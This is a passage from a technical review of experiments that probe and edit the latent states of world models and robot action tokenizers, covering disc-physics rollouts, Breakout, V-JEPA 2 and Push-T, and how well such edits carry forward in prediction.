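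Verbs were also not much easier to read from SALT's codes than from the VQ-VAE's. On a score that gives every verb equal weight, SALT reached 39.1, the VQ-VAE 37.3 and the original movements 53.0. SALT matched the original movements in plain accuracy (58.7 against 58.0 percent), but "move" and "put" make up 65 percent of the episodes, so a classifier can do well on that measure while missing rare verbs. SALT's 1.8-point advantage over the VQ-VAE on the equal-weight score seems too small to explain the 29-point difference in success.

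ActionPiece, the tokenizer of Lian and colleagues, also reached 71.9 percent on the same four tasks. They trained it without any language, to keep similar movements close together and different ones far apart, as measured by the hand's position, rotation and grip. Its policy was built on a model with about 4 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion, so the scores are not directly comparable. But better-organised codes can evidently help a robot without any training on verbs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how SALT's codes improve the policy.

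SALT's training may even discourage separate components for actions and objects. The language model has to produce the whole instruction, such as "fold the cloth in half", so codes that reveal the cloth also reduce the training loss. Li and colleagues did not report how well the codes predict the object.

*X-Tokenizer* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a designated component. It trains the first level of its codes to capture the general intention of a movement and leaves the details to later levels. Robots trained with these codes scored 69.25 on long tasks, compared with 61.0 with FAST. But the paper's example of an intention, "move to the cup", includes an object.

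### From movements to images

Li and colleagues measured codes for robot movements. They did not train an image decoder or a world model, so their 1.26-bit measurement and the losses from compression don't apply directly to WM3C.

The reason for the loss probably does apply to image models, which can also lose small details, as when DreamerV3 lost the ball in Pong. Closing a gripper changes far fewer pixels than folding a cloth, so training on images might preserve "fold" better than "grasp", depending on how large each change appears in the image.

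*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar concern about video models, that training only on pixels does not align the codes with meaning. Its training objective therefore includes a term that pulls the codes toward the features of another vision model.

But WM3C, unlike a tokenizer, receives every motor command directly and can combine many frames in its running memory, so it doesn't have to recover a push from one compressed picture. To find out how much verb meaning it keeps, an experimenter could train Li and colleagues' classifiers on sequences of c_verb from whole episodes, again giving WM3C the same word every time.

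### Learning words by predicting pictures

Predicting images can also help a model learn verbs. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026), each training example has a picture from before an action, a description of the action and a picture from after it. The model started with some visual training but no knowledge of language, and its main training combined three tasks.

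| Task | The model receives | The model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Both pictures | The description |
| Forward prediction | The earlier picture and the description | The later picture |
| Backward prediction | The later picture and the description | The earlier picture |

The model predicts numerical codes for image patches, not pixels. Most experiments used photographs that an image generator had edited to show the result of an action. Ma and colleagues measured learning by surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct word given both pictures and the preceding words. Lower surprisal means a better prediction.

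Replacing half of the captioning with forward and backward prediction reduced the surprisal of verbs in new verb–noun combinations from 8.53 to 8.05 bits. When captioning made up only a third of the training, the surprisal was 8.61 bits, slightly worse than with captioning alone. Predicting pictures apparently helps only when the training includes enough captioning.

Mixing training objectives sped up learning more for verbs than for nouns. With captioning alone, the model reached the halfway point of its improvement on verbs after about 500 training steps. With half captioning and half backward prediction, it needed about 340. For nouns, the best mixture reduced the steps needed only from about 490 to 440.

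When captioning made up half the training, the model learned result verbs in roughly 19 to 29 percent fewer steps than with captioning alone, while the number of steps for manner verbs changed by at most 5 percent in either direction. This makes sense because a pair of pictures shows that a drawer has opened but not how the hand moved.

These differences are less clear in the final scores. With the best mixture, surprisal fell by almost the same amount for result verbs (0.63 bits) and manner verbs (0.58 bits). On real videos, nouns gained about as much as verbs. In descriptions with a result verb, for example, the verb's surprisal fell by 0.28 bits and the noun's by 0.25. In another version of the training, which scored only the part the model had to supply, nouns in new combinations gained 0.50 bits and verbs only 0.25. The special benefit for verbs is therefore mostly faster learning on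 generated images.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned how actions relate to outcomes or had only benefited from more practice with pictures. They trained control models on the same pictures, but in the prediction tasks they swapped the descriptions of actions that began from the same picture. They then gave each model the wrong later picture and measured how much the surprisal of the correct word rose. It rose more in the models trained on the correct descriptions, so matching actions to outcomes mattered. The difference was similar for manner and result verbs.

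Another control makes it less certain that the model had learned a change. Ma and colleagues replaced one of the two pictures with one from an unrelated example. In models trained with backward prediction, replacing the later picture raised the surprisal of verbs in familiar combinations by 5.04 bits, but replacing the earlier one raised it by only 0.16 bits, so these models were mostly recognising the result of an action. In models trained with forward prediction, the increases were 1.76 and 1.85 bits, so those models used both pictures.

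A model that associates "open" with a picture of an open drawer may choose the right word without representing the drawer's movement. WM3C's c_verb could likewise encode an action's result without the movement that produces it. Swapping in the c_verb for "open" would then produce an open drawer in a single decoded frame, even if the transition model had not learned how a drawer opens.

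## Edits followed by continued prediction

A single decoded frame tests only the decoder, so to test the transition model, the experimenter has to let it continue from the edited state. With D for the decoder, T for the transition model and a for the motor commands, the pictures are

at once: D( v, c_object )

one step later: D( T( (v, c_object), a₁ ) )

two steps later: D( T( T( (v, c_object), a₁ ), a₂ ) )

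Only the later pictures depend on the transition model T. Comparing them with a rollout from the unedited state shows whether T's predictions reflect the edited value.

| Picture right after the edit | Later pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Follow the new value | The decoder and the transition model both use the component |
| Changes | Return to the unedited course | Only the decoder uses it |
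| Stays the same | Follow the new value | The transition model uses it, but a still picture can't show it, as with speed |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | Neither uses it, or other parts of the state hold the same information |

The correct result of a verb edit also depends on the motor commands, because in Meta-World the verb affects the arm only through them. If the experimenter changes c_verb from "push" to "pull" but replays the commands recorded during the push, an accurate model should still predict a push, though perhaps with a different reward. If the policy instead chooses new commands from the edited state, the arm should start to pull. If a verb edit changes the predicted movement even under replayed commands, this suggests that c_verb contains physical information, such as the gripper's position.

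### A velocity edit in a world of two discs

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a rollout test on a much simpler system. Two discs slide around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. The model receives their positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers rather than images, and its decoder also outputs numbers. Nothing in the scene acts, so there are no motor commands. The latent state has 192 numbers, 64 for each disc and 64 for the whole scene.

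The edit changes one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity and leaves its position alone. At that moment the discs are exactly where they were, but a few steps later the edited disc is somewhere else and may miss a collision. The procedure has five steps:

1. In 1,024 scenes, run the model up to step 7 twice, with the same past but with one velocity changed in the last observation. Subtract one latent state from the other.
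2. Find the four directions in the 192-dimensional space that together account for as much of these differences as possible.
3. Fit a linear formula that takes the true positions and velocities and the requested change, and gives the distance to move along each direction.
4. In a new scene, use the formula to calculate the edit and add it to the latent state once.
5. Let the model predict 12 more steps without observations or corrections, and compare them with a simulation in which the velocity really changed.

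If the columns of U are the four directions and c contains the four distances, the edit is

edited state = s + U c

The formula never receives the latent state the model would have reached by observing the changed velocity, so it cannot copy that state. Each direction can involve all 192 numbers, so the edit can change numbers outside the block for one disc.

Liu and Chen found that one or two directions were not enough and that four was the smallest number that worked, though they did not try three. The edits could change four velocities, two for each disc, so a smaller subspace could not have given each velocity its own direction.

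### The replication rule and the results

A trial succeeded only if it met five limits. The edited velocity had to be close to its target. Quantities calculated from the whole state, such as the distance between the discs, also had to be close to their targets. Values that the edit should not affect had to stay the same. The 12 predicted steps had to stay close to the simulation, and they could not include overlapping discs or impossible movements.

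A model passed if at least 80 percent of its trials with a collision and at least 80 percent of those without one succeeded. Liu and Chen used three models to choose the number of directions, fixed every setting, and then trained three new models from different random starting points. They had decided beforehand that at least two of the new models had to pass.

| New model | Successful trials without a collision | Successful trials with a collision | Outcome |
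|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

The result therefore exactly met the minimum the rule required. Each model needed its own four directions because separately trained networks arrange their latent states differently.

The comparison conditions rule out several other explanations.

| Condition | Question | Result in the new models |
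|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout | Can the model predict the unchanged scene? | Yes, in at least 92.2% of trials |
| Changed velocity given as an observation | Can the model predict the changed scene at all? | Yes, in at least 92.2% of trials |
| Whole difference between the two states added | Does writing into the latent state work correctly? | Yes, in all 1,536 trials |
| Edit that requests no change | Does the procedure itself disturb the model? | Behaved as required |
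| Random edit of equal size | Would any disturbance do? | No model passed |
| Edit for the wrong disc or the wrong time | Is the edit specific? | Behaved as required |

The second condition is particularly useful because it tests whether the model can predict the changed scene after observing the new velocity. If it can't, a wrong prediction after an edit isn't evidence that the edit itself failed. Nobody has reported this check for WM3C.

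The limits are fairly loose, however. In trials without a collision, the edited velocity could be off by about 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and the direction, and still be within its limit. The edits changed the velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, so for the two smaller changes it could have been within that limit without any edit. The random edits failed in all three models, so the intended edits did more than disturb the state, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how much more.

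The training data also helped, because half of the trajectories contained a sudden velocity change like the ones in the test, so the models were trained to predict what follows one. Liu and Chen did not test the four-direction edit on models trained only on ordinary trajectories. Such models would be more like a robot model trained on recordings.

Another test required changing both velocities of the same disc, although the directions and the formula had been fitted only to changes in one velocity. The median success rate over three models was 90.1 percent, compared with 97.0 percent when the models received the new velocities as observations. This is a small version of the recombination that designers want for verbs and objects, though combining two velocities of one disc is much easier than combining a push with a mug.

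### Position edits that passed without an edit

Liu and Chen also tried to shift a disc's position by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The predictions met the limits in all three models, but they also did so after a random edit of the same size and after no edit at all, so meeting them was not evidence that the intended edit had worked. The comparison with edits to the wrong disc also failed in every model.

The shifts were probably too small for the test to detect. If the limits were the same as for velocity, a position could be off by more than 0.21 and still count as correct, so even the largest shift was within the tolerance. Liu and Chen rightly conclude only that this test provides no evidence for a position edit that works. They don't conclude that the model lacks information about position or that no such edit could work.

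### Why four directions are not a module

One step after a velocity edit, almost all of its effect had left the four-dimensional velocity subspace. Liu and Chen measured this by fitting linear maps from each latent state to the next and calculating how much of the effect stayed in the subspace. Only 1.6 to 2.8 percent did, while four directions chosen at random out of 192 would contain about 2 percent of an evenly spread effect. So although the velocity edits succeeded, the model does not seem to keep velocity separate in four numbers.

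These four directions only let an experimenter put a new velocity into the model. The whole latent state then carries it forward, whereas a velocity module would have to keep the velocity and update it at each step. Liu and Chen therefore call the directions an "intervention-entry interface". The individual directions have no separate meaning, because rotating them within the subspace gives exactly the same edits.

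In any accurate model, some effects of an edit must spread to other components as prediction continues. A disc's velocity affects its own later position and, after a collision, the other disc. Similarly, an edit to WM3C's verb component should eventually change the object component if the arm moves the puck. The test should check whether the object component changes as it would after a real push.

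In an earlier study, *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) used a form of blanking to test whether predictions depend on information about contact. They trained three kinds of model to predict eight frames from the previous eight, again using object positions and velocities instead of images. They then used probes to find directions related to contact, suppressed them, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The effect was clearest during collisions, as expected if the models use those directions to predict the results of contact. The results were less clear for directions related to hidden objects, because the comparison edits were less effective at distinguishing a specific effect from general damage. Like other blanking edits, these show what information the predictions depend on, but not whether inserting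 "contact" would make the models predict a collision.

### Following the edit as it moves

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu investigated where the edit goes after it leaves the four directions. They calculated where the model's own dynamics should carry it. Let δ₀ be the edit and J_k the matrix of derivatives of the transition model at step k, taken along the unedited rollout. For a small edit, the difference between the edited and unedited states after k steps is approximately

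δ_k ≈ J_k−1 ⋯ J₁ J₀ δ₀

Multiplying the four original directions by the same matrices gives four new directions for each later step. Chen and Liu then measured, in three models, how much of the actual difference lay in the subspace spanned by the original directions and how much lay in the one spanned by the new directions for that step.

| Steps after the edit | In the original subspace | In the moving subspace |
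|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

So the useful directions change from one step to the next, but the edit remains compact. An experimenter who checked only the original directions one step later could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model had discarded the edit.

This is compatible with Liu and Chen's finding that directions fitted at step 7 also worked for edits at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, because each of those was a new edit made at a different step. The same four directions can work for adding a velocity at any of these steps even if the model stores it in other directions afterwards. The directions of the moving subspace also depend on the scene, because the matrices do.

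Chen and Liu checked that the moving edit still affects the future. At a later step they took the unedited state, added the correction predicted by the matrices, and restarted the model. They compared its errors with those of the original edit and of no edit:

recovery = ( E_none − E_restart ) / ( E_none − E_edit )

Recovery is 0 if the restart does no better than no edit and 1 if it does as well as the original edit. Across nine models, median recovery ranged from 0.744 to 1.034. Seven of ten models passed the full test, which also compared the restart with corrections that were reversed, meant for the other disc, or pointed in another direction. Of the other three, one had failed a basic accuracy check before the test, and two had high recovery but did not meet all the requirements for showing that the effect was specific.

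The result also held in an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that has no separate blocks for the two discs. The LSTM needed six directions instead of four, and recovery was between 0.894 and 0.986. Here Chen and Liu calculated the edit from the latent state the model reached after observing the new velocity, so the experiment supports their account of how an edit moves but doesn't show that a simple formula could produce one.

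The matrices are less reliable for large edits. For edits about a tenth as large as the original, a linear map almost perfectly ranked 52 directions by their effect on the next eight steps. But when Chen and Liu used a single linear map at the unedited state to predict the effect of the full edit, the typical error was 19 to 116 percent of the effect. A direction found with tiny changes may therefore be unreliable for replacing "push" with "pull".

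They don't claim to have found a small, self-contained state inside the model. To do that, they would have to show that the next values of a few numbers in the latent state can be predicted from those numbers alone.

### Breakout, Pong and a correlation of 0.97

Work on larger models that learn from images has not met the same standard. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 codes and uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next codes. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image.

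Zhang trained linear probes to read the positions of the ball and the paddles from the models' internal states. In Pong, the probes were accurate for both models, with R² of at least 0.95 for the ball. In Breakout, the best scores for the ball's horizontal position were 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, and the scores for its vertical position were below 0.6.

The score for the paddle in Breakout was above 0.999 in both models, but a linear probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989, so this result is almost no evidence of what the models learned. The result for the ball is better evidence, because the probe on raw pixels did worse than always guessing the ball's average position.

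Zhang then edited IRIS on Breakout. With h for the state inside a middle layer of the transformer and w for the direction found by a probe, the edit was

h′ = h + α w

The number α sets the size of the edit. Zhang measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next code with and without the edit. The correlation between the size of the edit and this divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

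The experiment goes beyond a decoder test, because the transformer is the part of IRIS that predicts the future. But the correlation measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed correctly. It would be just as high if moving along the "ball to the right" direction made the ball disappear.

Almost any direction that affects the predictions should also give a high correlation, so an arbitrary direction could produce Zhang's result. KL divergence is zero when there is no edit, and in a smooth model it grows roughly with the square of the edit's size for small edits. Over evenly spaced sizes starting at zero, the correlation between an edit's size and its square is √(15/16), or about 0.97.

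Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and no continued rollout, and calls editing along a single direction coarse. A stronger test would be to edit the ball's position, have IRIS predict the next 10 or 20 frames, and check whether the ball continues from its new position and bounces where it should.

### When one component holds only part of a factor

An edit can also fail because it changes too little. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, examined how two large video models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, internally represent the direction of motion. They used short simulated videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions.

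They trained a linear probe to read the direction of motion, removed everything the probe used, and trained another on what was left. In the layers where direction first became easy to read, they could repeat this roughly 40 to 50 times before the probes failed. The model therefore holds many partly redundant representations of direction.

Editing along a single probe's direction barely changed the reading. The average error was still more than 80 degrees, where about 90 would mean no effect. Editing along all of the probes' directions together reduced it to below 0.5 degrees. In a stricter test, Joseph and colleagues read the edited states with a separate probe trained on other videos. The error fell from 82.9 degrees to 11.9 after an edit with 20 probes, but stayed above 50 with five or fewer.

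A small example shows how this could mislead someone who edits a verb component. Suppose a model calculates the verb by averaging 40 numbers, each of which is 1 for "push" and −1 for "pull". Ten are in c_verb and 30 are in c_object. After a swap that correctly changes all ten numbers in c_verb to "pull", the average is

( 30 · 1 + 10 · (−1) ) / 40 = 0.5

The result is still closer to "push", so the rollout might hardly change. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the verb, when it represents the verb very robustly. A probe on c_object would reveal the other 30 numbers.

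Joseph and colleagues measured the effect of their edits with probes rather than continued prediction, so their results don't show how the edited direction would affect later frames. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* (2026) adds some evidence that the model uses information about motion direction. It reports that this information occupies a subspace covering 57 percent of V-JEPA 2's latent dimensions, and that removing the subspace had 43 times the effect of removing random directions.

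These results look very different from those for the discs, where four directions were enough. Part of the reason may be that V-JEPA 2 has to work out motion from pixels, while the disc model receives velocities as numbers. The method may also matter. Liu and Chen compared two states that differed only in one velocity, and a single direction found this way can change many redundant copies at once. A probe needs only enough information to make an accurate prediction, so editing along the directions it finds can leave most of the copies unchanged. The number of directions needed for an edit therefore depends partly on how the experimenter chose them.

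### An arm that moves and a block that doesn't

*A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, describes informal attempts to edit LeWorldModel, a small world model, on Push-T, where an arm pushes a block. The attempts produced a failure that is especially relevant to robots, but the tests used only ten frames, so the results are suggestive at best.

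The model has no image decoder, so orikabeli trained one, along with small networks that estimate the positions of the arm and the block from the latent state. Some edits moved the arm while mostly preserving the rest of the scene. One type of swap worked only when the block had the same angle in both frames, because otherwise it also turned the block. Every edit that moved the block also moved the arm by nearly as much.

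orikabeli's explanation is that the block moves only when the arm does in the training data, so the encoder never had to learn to separate them. This is plausible, and the same is true of a puck that moves only when a gripper pushes it. But the latent state does contain both positions, because the small networks could read each of them accurately (R² of at least 0.984). The difficulty is in changing one position without the other. Better editing methods might still achieve this, although several attempts with a sparse autoencoder failed.

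The post also complicates the lesson from V-JEPA 2. orikabeli repeated Joseph and colleagues' method and found that the arm's position was spread over about 21 directions, yet editing along one of them could move the arm. A factor can apparently have many readable copies while the network relies mainly on one. The layers best for reading were also best for editing, but a readable layer was not always a good place to edit. Probes could read the block's position fairly well in the encoder's first layer, but edits became selective only in the last few layers.

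All of these edits changed the encoder but not the part that predicts the future, so they don't show whether an arm moved by an edit would stay in its new place. To test the explanation based on the training data, orikabeli suggests training the model further on frames in which the arm and the block are placed independently, then repeating the edits.
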